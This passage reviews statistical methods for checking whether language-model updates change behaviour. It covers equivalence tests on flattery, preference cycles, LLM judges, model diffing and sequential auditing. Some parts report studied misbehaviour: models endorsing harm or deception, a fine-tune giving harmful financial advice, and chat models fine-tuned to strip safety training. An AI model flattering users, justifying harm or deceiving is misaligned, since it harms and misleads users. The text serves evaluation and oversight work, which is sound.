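| New version wins | 90% interval for d′ | Significant difference? | Within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 of 680 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 360 of 680 | −0.01 to 0.22 | No | No |
| 390 of 680 | 0.15 to 0.38 | Yes | No |
| 2,600 of 5,000 | 0.03 to 0.11 | Yes | Yes |

With 360 wins, we can conclude only that the test was too small. A result of 2,600 wins out of 5,000 shows a real difference that is smaller than the limit. For example, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports that four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the limit of ±10.

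The figure of 680 is a best case. If the true d′ is 0.1, halfway to the limit, the test needs about 1,950 comparisons for the same chance of passing. In Christensen's example of a duo-trio test with 100 trials and a limit equivalent to a d′ of about 1.5, identical products pass 96% of the time, but products with a true d′ of about 1.1 pass only 38% of the time, even though they are within the limit. A tighter limit also requires more comparisons. Showing that d′ lies within ±0.1 takes about 2,700 when the true d′ is zero.

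If only an increase matters, as with flattery, the tester can drop the lower limit. Showing that d′ is below 0.2 then takes about 490 comparisons. A triangle test would need about 103,000, so it is of little use for ruling out small changes.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies TOST to right-or-wrong questions that both versions answer. Here the sample size depends on p_d, the share of questions that only one version gets right:

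n = (z_α + z)² × p_d / (limit)²

A typical p_d on the benchmark MMLU was 14%, and Singh calculates that showing equal accuracy to within 2 percentage points then takes 2,164 questions. But Singh uses a z of 0.842, which gives equally accurate versions only a 60% chance of passing both one-sided tests. An 80% chance requires a z of 1.282 and about 3,000 questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) also uses the questions that only one version answers correctly, but it tests whether the new version gets more of them wrong than chance would explain. This test can find a decline but can't rule one out.

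Equivalence tests on many attributes need no Bonferroni correction if the developer claims equivalence only if every attribute passes. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* explains that a false claim would require an attribute that differs to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring every attribute to pass lowers power, however. If an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 independent attributes, it has only a 1% chance of passing on all of them. Raising that 1% to 80% takes about 1,400 comparisons per attribute.

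### Who should set the limit

Developers rarely state a limit. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one that stores its weights with less precision, performs as well as the original. None gave a numerical limit in advance.

The limit can decide the outcome, so the tester has to set it before seeing the data. *PRISM* (2026) reports that five effects all fell within ±7 percentage points, but the researchers added this limit at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing the main results, and they rightly call the analysis exploratory. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a limit of 5 points in advance, basing it on the gap of 30 to 48 points between strong and weak models. It also reported results for limits of 3 and 7 points.

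That reasoning suits a buyer choosing between models, but not a safety check, because a change that is small compared with the gap between models can still harm many people. The limit for a safety check should depend on how much harm a change could do. As calculated earlier, a d′ of 0.2 can roughly double the share of extreme answers. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether twice as many extremely flattering answers would be acceptable, given how many people use the model and how vulnerable some of them are.

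The team that wants to release the update is badly placed to set the limit, because a looser limit makes its update easier to approve. A safety team with the authority to block the release, or an outside evaluator or regulator, would have less reason to be lenient. Whoever sets the limit should consult people who know the harm, such as clinicians for conversations about mental health. The developer can still estimate how much testing each limit would require, which matters because halving the limit quadruples the number of comparisons.

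*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) publishes the tightest limit the data support instead of choosing one, so readers can apply their own standard. For a version that wins 350 of 680 comparisons, that limit is a d′ of about 0.16. This is tight enough for a reader who would accept 0.2, but a reader who insists on 0.1 would need a larger test.

Several updates can each stay within the limit and still add up to a large change. Five updates that each raise d′ for flattery by 0.15 would all be within ±0.2, but together they would raise it by 0.75. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

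### An average does not bound the worst prompt

An equivalence test puts a bound only on the average difference across the tested prompts. As in the earlier example, a d′ of about 0.2 can come from an update that always wins on about 12% of prompts and changes nothing on the rest. If that 12% came from users in distress, the average would be a poor measure of the harm.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points. Yet 9.1% of answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Of 1,707 publicly recorded comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

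*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) found something similar when language models revised the software through which they play games. After two revisions, the average score on 20 new games rose by 2.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. On individual games, the average change ranged from a gain of 20.4 points to a loss of 15.0.

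Even the average can be wrong if it comes from a judge's scores. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) shows that these scores need not rise in proportion to quality. If one version's answers vary more in quality than the other's, the difference in average score can hide or distort the true difference in average quality.

To put a bound on the change for each prompt, the tester has to sample many answers per prompt. Showing that d′ lies within ±0.2 on one prompt takes the same 680 pairs as before, so a set of 200 prompts takes 136,000. A looser bound of ±1 takes about 27 pairs per prompt, or 5,400 in all, and would catch a version that flatters nearly every time on a prompt where the old one did not. Even if none of the 200 prompts had changed, about 40 would fail the test by chance, so the tester would need to collect more answers for the prompts that fail. The result would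 apply only to those 200 prompts.

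## What does it mean when comparisons among several versions contradict each other?

Suppose raters prefer version B of a model to version A, and version C to version B, but prefer A to C. These results form a cycle, so no ranking of the three versions agrees with all of them. Cycles often arise by chance, but if one is real, the developer can't infer how two versions compare from how each did against a third. Most models go through a long chain of updates, and a developer who tests each version only against the one before it has to rely on that kind of inference to judge the chain's overall effect.

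### What Thurstone's model rules out

Psychologists use two conditions to describe consistent choices. Suppose raters choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time.

Weak stochastic transitivity: they choose x over z at least half the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity means that if judges choose x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then they choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices.

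The simplest form of Thurstone's model satisfies both, because distances along a line add up. If C is ahead of B by a d′ of 0.2 and B is ahead of A by 0.3, then C is ahead of A by 0.5. The expected win rates are 55.6% for C over B, 58.4% for B over A, and 63.8% for C over A. A cycle would require C's mean to be above B's, B's above A's, and A's above C's, which is impossible.

The strong condition can fail if the impressions have unequal spreads or are correlated. Suppose C is 0.5 standard deviations better than B, and B is 0.1 better than A. Impressions of B and C are correlated at 0.5, and neither is correlated with impressions of A. C then beats B 69% of the time but beats A, the weakest version, only 66% of the time. The weak condition still holds, because the version with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity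 of Preferences*, note that this is true of all such models with normally distributed impressions.

If answer quality doesn't follow a bell curve, even a single quality scale can produce a cycle. Suppose version A's answers always score 2. Version B's score 3 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, and version C's score 4 40% of the time and 1 otherwise. If raters always choose the better answer, B beats A 60% of the time, C beats B 64% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. Updates that make most answers better and a few much worse could cause such a cycle.

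### A cycle from accuracy, warmth and brevity

Cycles are easier to produce when versions differ in several attributes.

| Version | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worst | Best | Middle |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Best | Middle | Worst |

A rater who chooses the answer that is better on more attributes can produce a cycle, choosing B over A because B is more accurate and briefer, C over B because C is more accurate and warmer, and A over C because A is warmer and briefer. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with rigor, vividness and richness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) suggests that such cycles are widespread in benchmark results when two models are compared by counting which is better on more measures, such as accuracy, running time and output length.

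The result depends on the rater's rule as much as on the versions. If each version gets 3 points for best, 2 for middle and 1 for worst on each attribute, a rater who looks only at the attribute where the two answers differ most will choose A over B for its warmth, B over C for its brevity and C over A for its accuracy, which is the same cycle in reverse. A rater who adds up the points with fixed weights can't produce a cycle, because each version gets a single total.

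### Chance, divided raters and shifting criteria

Three comparisons between three versions have eight possible outcomes. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by Regenwetter and his co-authors, points out that six of them are transitive. The other two are cycles, so if the versions are identical and the tester uses new answers for each pair, a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. Collecting more votes doesn't lower that rate, since each win rate is still equally likely to fall on either side of 50%.

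When the versions do differ, more comparisons make false cycles less common. If each update raises d′ by 0.1, a test with 101 comparisons per pair will show a false cycle about 14% of the time, and one with 1,001 about 0.15%. A sensible rule is to accept a cycle as real only if all three win rates are significantly above one half in the direction of the cycle. If the significance test on each win rate has a 5% false-positive rate, three identical versions would meet this rule only 0.025% of the time.

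A real cycle can come from raters who disagree about what matters. Suppose a third of raters care only about accuracy and rank the versions in the table C, B, A from best to worst. Another third care only about brevity and rank them B, A, C, and the rest care only about warmth and rank them A, C, B. Each rater is consistent, yet B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A single rater can also produce a cycle by judging factual prompts on accuracy, personal ones on warmth and simple requests on brevity. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which tests for cyclic patterns in votes from Arena, warns that pooling prompts and voters can create these patterns.

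The remaining possibility is that a rater changes criterion from pair to pair, like the one who looks only at the largest difference. To distinguish this from divided opinion, the tester can give each rater all three pairs, using the same three answers to one prompt. If raters change criterion, the cycle will appear in individual raters' choices, whereas if they merely disagree with each other, it will appear only in the totals. Some individual cycles will occur by chance, so the tester should also measure how often raters produce them with three answers from the same version.

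### Are people's preferences ever cyclic?

Psychologists have reported many cycles in human choices since Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Regenwetter and his co-authors argue that most of this evidence is compatible with preferences that are transitive at every moment but vary over time.

In one example, an adviser meets a student three times a week. She chooses the alumni center over the library two-thirds of the time, and she chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center just as often. She follows a consistent rule, even though her choices seem irrational. She always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day.

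Such a mixture of rankings can produce a cycle, but only within limits. The probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For a cycle, this means the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. The adviser's choices are exactly at this limit. If three versions beat each other in a cycle with win rates of 70%, the sum is 210%, and no mixture of transitive rankings can explain the cycle. With win rates of 55%, the sum is only 165%, so varying preferences could explain it.

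Regenwetter and colleagues used this kind of limit to reanalyze Tversky's main experiment, in which eight students chose between five gambles, judging each pair 20 times. Six students' choices fell outside the limits, but only one student's were significantly outside them, even though Tversky had selected the eight because they seemed prone to cycles. In 107 other data sets that pooled choices from many people, only four violations were significant, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the experiment with 18 people and three sets of gambles. Only one person's choices violated the limits significantly, in two of the three sets.

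The reanalysis also shows why counting cycles is misleading. In the new experiment, the two data sets with significant violations of transitivity contained 29 and 46 cycles, while twelve data sets with no significant violation contained more than 29. The statistical test was reasonably sensitive, rejecting transitive preferences for 76.6% of randomly chosen alternatives in simulations. Still, a good fit doesn't prove that people's preferences were transitive, since a mixture that included some cyclic preferences might fit as well.

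Language models' choices can look like a mixture of rankings too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare 50 items on each of four tasks, such as judging which joke was funnier or which city was larger. They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and found that one ranking with independent noise could not explain the shortfall, even with the prompt and the order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new comparisons better. Even on city size, a factual question, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in some of its rankings and 41st in the main one. The researchers caution that their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from correlated noise.

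### Cycles in LLM judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of cycles in judgments of chatbot answers. It used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order. The researchers averaged the probability it assigned to each answer and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

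Their first measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's three verdicts are not transitive. It includes some patterns with ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The second measure also takes into account how far the judge's probabilities are from being consistent. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict each comparison from the other two:

log-odds(A over B) = log-odds(A over C) − log-odds(B over C)

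The measure is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

The table shows the first measure for four trios of models, with and without the range that counts as a tie.

| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
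| Both gaps large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large gap, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small gap, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both gaps small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, contradictions were most common when all three models were close in quality, as versions of one model usually are. The second measure also rose, from 0.112 for the trio with the largest quality gaps to 0.143 for the trio with the smallest.

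Most of the contradictions disappear when ties are not counted, and many of those that involve ties may not be real contradictions. If a judge reports a tie whenever two impressions differ by less than 0.5, and A is 0.3 above B and B is 0.3 above C, the judge will call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but prefer A to C because they differ by 0.6. Thurstone's model with a threshold predicts this pattern.

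Position bias accounts for much of the rest. In the closest trio, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other on 68 instructions, and on 67 of these, reversing the order of the answers changed at least one preference. Only one contradiction occurred on the 217 instructions where order never changed a preference. With this judge, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than showing each pair in one random order.

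Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged over all instructions, but one appeared when they used a single judgment per pair in random order. Even when they used both orders, the win rates were not fully consistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such gaps were enough to change rankings. When the researchers ranked the models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, only 20% of models kept the same rank regardless of the opponent.

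Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 67.96% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a group connected by a loop of preferences, not the share of comparisons that were cyclic. They treated a verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie, which links two answers in both directions. One clear win and two such ties are therefore enough to put three answers in a group, and a judge that can only distinguish answers when their difference in quality exceeds some threshold would often produce this pattern.

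They also tried to train a more consistent judge. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and removed the comparisons that disagreed with that ranking, about 20% of the training data. Fine-tuning a smaller model on the remaining data instead of all of it made the judge more consistent, reducing the share of answers in such groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

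A judge can be consistent without judging quality well. One that always picks the longer answer, for example, will never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect something similar of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged quality poorly but produced very few contradictions when ties were not counted. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) calls intransitivity a weak signal for choosing a judge. In that study, Gemma-3-4B produced contradictions far more often than GPT-5.4-nano, but its rankings did not agree significantly less with human rankings.

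### Testing whether one scale fits

A set of win rates can be free of cycles and still not fit on one scale. The fit can't be tested with only two versions, because some value of d′ fits any win rate. Three versions give three win rates but only two independent distances, which leaves one check on the fit. Ten versions give 45 win rates and nine independent distances, which leaves 36 checks.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test. The tester first chooses the curve F, such as the normal or the logistic, that turns a distance into a win rate. Half the votes serve to estimate each model's position on the scale, and the other half serve to check the predictions. If one model wins w of its k votes against another in the second half, and the predicted win rate is F, then the test statistic is

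T = sum over pairs of [w(w − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2F × w/k + F²]

On average, T equals the sum of the squared gaps between the true and predicted win rates, so it should be near zero if the scale fits. To set a threshold for concluding that it doesn't fit, the tester simulates votes from models that fit the scale and uses the value that T exceeds in 5% of simulations.

In public votes on chatbots, both curves fit the nine models with the most votes fairly well. With 21 models, T exceeded the threshold in about 60% of random splits of the data. Some of this misfit may come from position bias, because the test treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons that should give the same result. The test is also less sensitive with fewer models, so the good fit for nine models is weaker evidence for the curves than it appears.

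*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 1.8 million Arena votes, comparisons between versions of the same model were more one-sided than their Bradley-Terry scores implied, as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger (95% interval 20% to 76%). The estimate falls to 19% when ties count as half-wins. A likely explanation is that similar models share most of their quirks, so raters' impressions of them are correlated and small differences stand out.

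A developer who estimates the win rate between two versions from their leaderboard scores will tend to get a figure too close to 50%. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 votes comparing two models directly were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. When the votes compared them with other models instead, an error of 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes the tester collected.

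### Small steps in one direction

Suppose each update makes a model slightly more flattering, with a d′ of 0.1. The table shows how many comparisons a directional test needs to detect the change since the original version, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Updates since the original | d′ from the original | Expected win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.8% | 1,940 |
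| 2 | 0.2 | 55.6% | 487 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 63.8% | 79 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 76.0% | 21 |

A developer who runs 500 comparisons after each update will probably miss any given step. If the steps all go in the same direction, though, about 21 comparisons between the tenth update and the original would be enough to detect the total change. If the steps go in random directions, they would typically add up to a d′ of about 0.32, which takes roughly 190 comparisons to detect.

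The developer could instead add up the ten measured steps, but this takes more votes and gives a less precise result. With 1,000 votes per step, the total has a standard error of about 0.18, while a direct comparison with 1,000 votes has a standard error of 0.06. The sum can also be biased. If successive versions are as closely correlated as Bakshi and colleagues' results suggest, but the tenth resembles the original no more than an unrelated model does, the ten steps will add up to 1.37 where a direct comparison gives 1.0.

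If the preferences form a cycle, the sum can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a developer releases versions A, B and C from the earlier table in that order, and equal numbers of raters favor accuracy, brevity and warmth. B beats A and C beats B, each with 67% of the votes. Each win corresponds to a d′ of 0.61, so the sum is 1.22 and C should beat A 81% of the time. In fact, A beats C 67% of the time, so most users like the final version less than the original even though both updates passed their preference tests.

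A direct comparison with a fixed older version, the reference, would reveal this. The developer should store the reference model, not only its answers, so testers can generate new answers when the prompts change.

The comparison with the previous version is still necessary, because comparison with a distant reference measures the latest change poorly. If the new version's d′ from the reference rises from 2.0 to 2.1, its win rate against the reference rises only from 92.1% to 93.1%. A direct comparison with the previous version would show a win rate of 52.8%, or 2.8 points above an even split. When win rates against the reference approach 100%, the developer can add a more recent reference and keep the old one for occasional checks.

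*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) recommends comparing all pairs for three or fewer models. The new version, the previous version and the reference make three pairs, and the comparison of the previous version with the reference is usually available from the last update. The three results also provide a consistency check, since the d′ between the new version and the reference should equal the sum of the other two. With 1,000 comparisons per pair and small differences, a discrepancy above about 0.19 is statistically significant.

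If the check fails, the developer should break down the votes by rater and type of prompt, then ask separate directional questions about accuracy, warmth and brevity. The versions may well have a clear order on each attribute even when they don't on overall preference. The developer must still judge which attribute should decide the release. If the model gives medical advice and C is the most accurate version, there is a good case for choosing C even though most raters prefer A.

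## Which changes after fine-tuning have such comparisons found?

Comparisons of two versions' answers have mostly found changes in format, length, tone and factual accuracy. Some have also found an increase in harmful advice or toxic language. The results are clearest for changes that researchers deliberately built into a model, though one such experiment found side effects of the training and missed the intended behavior. The differences were fainter in the one comparison of two commercial releases described below.

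### From a guess to a tested difference

Pope and colleagues sort the prompts into groups on similar subjects and have both versions answer every prompt with the same settings. As described earlier, they use the answers to some prompts to find differences and the answers to other prompts to test them. For each group, GPT-5 describes a difference based on the first set of answers. A cheaper LLM judge then scores how well each answer in the second set fits the description of the old version, and the researchers check whether the old version's answers score higher than the new version's.

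The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from the old version scores higher than one from the new version. An AUC of 0.5 means that the description doesn't help the judge at all. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spreads, the AUC equals the expected share of correct choices in a 2-AFC, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

An AUC of 0.74, for example, gives a d′ of √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.74) = 0.91. Because the judge sees one answer at a time, this d′ can't be compared directly with a d′ from paired choices.

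With more than a hundred descriptions to test, some would pass by luck. Pope and colleagues chose the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure over a Bonferroni correction. On average, it should keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the descriptions that pass. For 135 descriptions, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/135, the second with 5% × 2/135 and so on. The tester then accepts the last description whose p-value is below its threshold, along with all those before it.

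### Recovering 36 known personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds a known difference by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person. They used 36 personas, such as a supporter of gun rights, a Hindu or someone interested in music. The prompts asked whether the model would make a given statement, and the main results for each persona come from statements about the other 35 personas' subjects. For instance, when a prompt concerned same-sex attraction, the model with the Hindu persona cited the Vedas, and the method described it as answering "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

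On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed, with 80 judgments for each. Their average AUC was 0.94, equivalent to a d′ of 2.2. When the judge applied the same descriptions to prompts on other subjects, the AUC was 0.88, equivalent to a d′ of 1.7.

A description can distinguish two versions without naming the real cause of the difference, so another language model checked whether each description matched the persona. On average 65% did, and the rest mostly described related but vaguer traits. This check is somewhat rough, because on a sample of 60 descriptions, two of the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, and one agreed with the model 83% of the time and the other 77%.

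In every run, at least one description named the persona, but some personas were much harder to recover than others. A wish to influence the world appeared in 88% of descriptions, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model rarely expressed that view even when instructed to. Atheism and support for gun rights appeared in slightly under half, mainly where the statements touched on related subjects. A tester who doesn't know what has changed therefore needs prompts on many subjects.

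These personas are an easy test because a d′ of 2.2 is a very large difference. The researchers also created that difference with an instruction, not by fine-tuning. The experiment shows that the method can find and describe an obvious change, but it gives little evidence about subtle ones.

### Distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning

Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three real changes to model weights. In the first, reasoning distillation, developers had trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on step-by-step reasoning written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. In the second, Pope and colleagues edited the weights of a Llama 3 model to replace ten facts. In the third, other researchers had fine-tuned Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter.

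The prompts came from three sets. Persona contains statements on 135 subjects, BOLD contains openings of Wikipedia sentences for the models to complete, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The counts in the table are averages of three runs, and the AUC and d′ cover only descriptions that passed.

| Change | Prompts | Descriptions tested | Passed | Average AUC | d′ |
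|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.91 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.77 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.626 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.78 |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.76 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
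| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.588 | 0.31 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.578 | 0.28 |

The averages overstate the typical difference because they leave out descriptions that failed. Across all descriptions and prompt sets, the average AUC was 0.675 for distillation (d′ = 0.64), 0.627 for editing (d′ = 0.46) and 0.502 for unlearning (d′ = 0.01).

The distilled model stayed on topic, reasoned step by step, described itself as an AI and rejected harmful requests more consistently. The original model drifted into anecdotes and sometimes endorsed harm or deception. The training targeted reasoning, so the greater caution was a side effect. Pope and colleagues suggest that the caution came from DeepSeek-R1's own training on human feedback.

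Knowledge editing had stranger effects. One of the ten new facts was a false claim that an 18th-century theater director had died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterward, the model's output often turned to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and when asked to complete sentences about entertainers, the model described many of them as political figures. It also answered personal statements with diagnostic labels and rating scales, as if giving a psychological test. Some descriptions suggested that it had become more likely to justify harm or deception.

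A benchmark with "yes" and "no" answers would have missed nearly all of this. Editing changed the probability of agreeing with the Persona statements by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. After distillation, agreement with statements about narcissism rose by less than 4 points, yet the judge could separate the two versions' full answers with an AUC of 0.90, because one version bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements and the other analyzed them step by step.

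The model that had unlearned Harry Potter showed no confirmed change on Persona. On BOLD, it left more blanks, wrote vaguer completions and made more factual errors. None of the descriptions of these changes mentioned Harry Potter, so the method found damage outside the subject the developers had tried to remove.

The method confirmed no changes on Persona, which is good evidence that it doesn't produce large numbers of false positives, but weaker evidence that unlearning had no effect there. The researchers collected 400 judgments for each unlearning description. By their planning formula, that gives an 80% chance of detecting an AUC of about 0.62, or a d′ of 0.44, at the strictest threshold. Detecting a d′ of 0.2 would take about 1,900 judgments per description. The answers were also no longer than 112 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the comparison would have missed a change that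 appears only late in a long answer.

The number of confirmed differences also depends on the judge. In a separate comparison of judges on knowledge editing, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt set passed with the usual judge, a Qwen model, but only 14 passed with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 17 with GPT-5 nano. With all three judges, distillation had the most confirmed differences and unlearning the fewest, so the ranking of the three changes is more trustworthy than any one count. The test costs about nine cents per description, so a developer could afford to run it with two judges.

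### What changed between two releases of Gemini

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two ways of searching for differences between model versions using only their answers. In the first, a language model lists the differences between the answers in each pair, software groups similar differences, and the model writes one description of each group.

The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. A separate "reader" model processes both versions' answers, and the autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable pattern in the text. The method looks for features that are active more often for one version's answers than for the other's. It examines the internal activity of the reader, not of the two versions being compared.

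The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested the descriptions on 500 others. The tests used the paired judging described earlier, in which the judge may also answer "neither". The researchers report how often a description applied to either answer and, when it did, how often the judge picked the expected version. The table shows some results of the first method.

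| Version pair | Description of the new version | Applied to | Judge picked the expected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini releases | Uses tables | 11.4% of prompts | 96.5% |
| Two Gemini releases | Uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen trained on risky financial advice | Gives harmful or unethical advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen trained on risky financial advice | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
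| Gemma trained to assume a female user | Gives much shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma trained to assume a female user | States invented or incorrect facts | 26.5% | 72.0% |

The Gemini releases were the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more structure and less continuous, conversational prose than the stable version. The researchers confirmed part of this by counting the answers with tables, which rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and those with typeset equations, which rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented these changes.

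This case is the closest to an ordinary update, and its differences were the hardest to predict. With the first method, the judge picked the expected version only 63.4% of the time on average, compared with more than 87% for the two models that researchers had deliberately altered. With the second method, the average was 72.3%. A developer checking a real release should therefore not expect the success rates found with deliberately altered models.

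The two methods often found the same change but described it at different levels. For example, the first found that the preview used tables to organize information, while the second found that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. The first method's descriptions are easier to turn into questions for raters, but the second method can catch details that a general summary leaves out, and only it explicitly identified the increase in mathematical notation.

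### Finding the side effects but missing the cause

The fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice on only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), but the advice was easy to recognize. Because the judge could answer "neither" on the other prompts, the result was 17 to 0, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance about once in 65,000 tests. A forced choice between the two versions would have hidden this. If raters guess on the other 483 prompts, the expected win rate is only 51.7%, which 500 comparisons usually can't distinguish from 50%. A "neither" option is therefore much better than a forced choice for detecting a behavior that appears on few prompts.

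Neither method found the behavior that researchers had trained into the Gemma model, an unspoken assumption that the user is a woman. Both found that its answers had become shorter and sometimes repetitive, and the first method also found the invented facts. These descriptions were correct, but a developer who read them would not have learned what the training was for.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* then investigated why. The fine-tuned model did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal this assumption. The researchers generated 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. A larger check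 on 513 especially suitable prompts gave the same result.

The judge was also inconsistent. It labeled one answer as assuming a female user because the answer recommended modest dress "especially for women", but labeled another answer with the same phrase neutral. To solve both problems, the tester would have needed prompts on clothing, health or relationships, where such an assumption shows, and a clearer definition of what counts as one, rather than a better search method.

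### Betting that a behavior has changed

A developer who already knows which behavior to watch doesn't need to search for changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that checks one behavior as the answers come in and stops as soon as the evidence of a change is strong enough.

Both versions answer the same prompt, and a program gives each answer a behavior score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets that the two versions' scores follow different distributions. After each prompt the fortune changes as follows:

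new fortune = old fortune × [1 + φ(b_old) − φ(b_new)] / e^ε

Here b_old and b_new are the scores of the two answers, and φ is the betting strategy. A small neural network learns φ only from earlier prompts, so φ can't be fitted to the scores it is used to bet on. The values of φ stay between −½ and ½, which keeps the fortune positive. The tolerance ε is zero if the tester wants to detect any change in the scores.

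If the versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b_old) and φ(b_new) are equal on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy can be expected to increase the fortune. By Ville's inequality, the fortune then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every prompt and announce a change as soon as the fortune reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the scores do differ, the network learns to bet on the difference. A fortune that grows by 1% per prompt reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

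The test compares whole distributions of scores, not only their averages, so it can detect an update that makes extreme answers more common but leaves average toxicity unchanged. A win rate can miss such an update.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten intermediate versions of each. For Llama 3, their test detected a change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. Detecting larger changes took fewer prompts, often only hundreds. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, although each estimate comes from only 24 runs.

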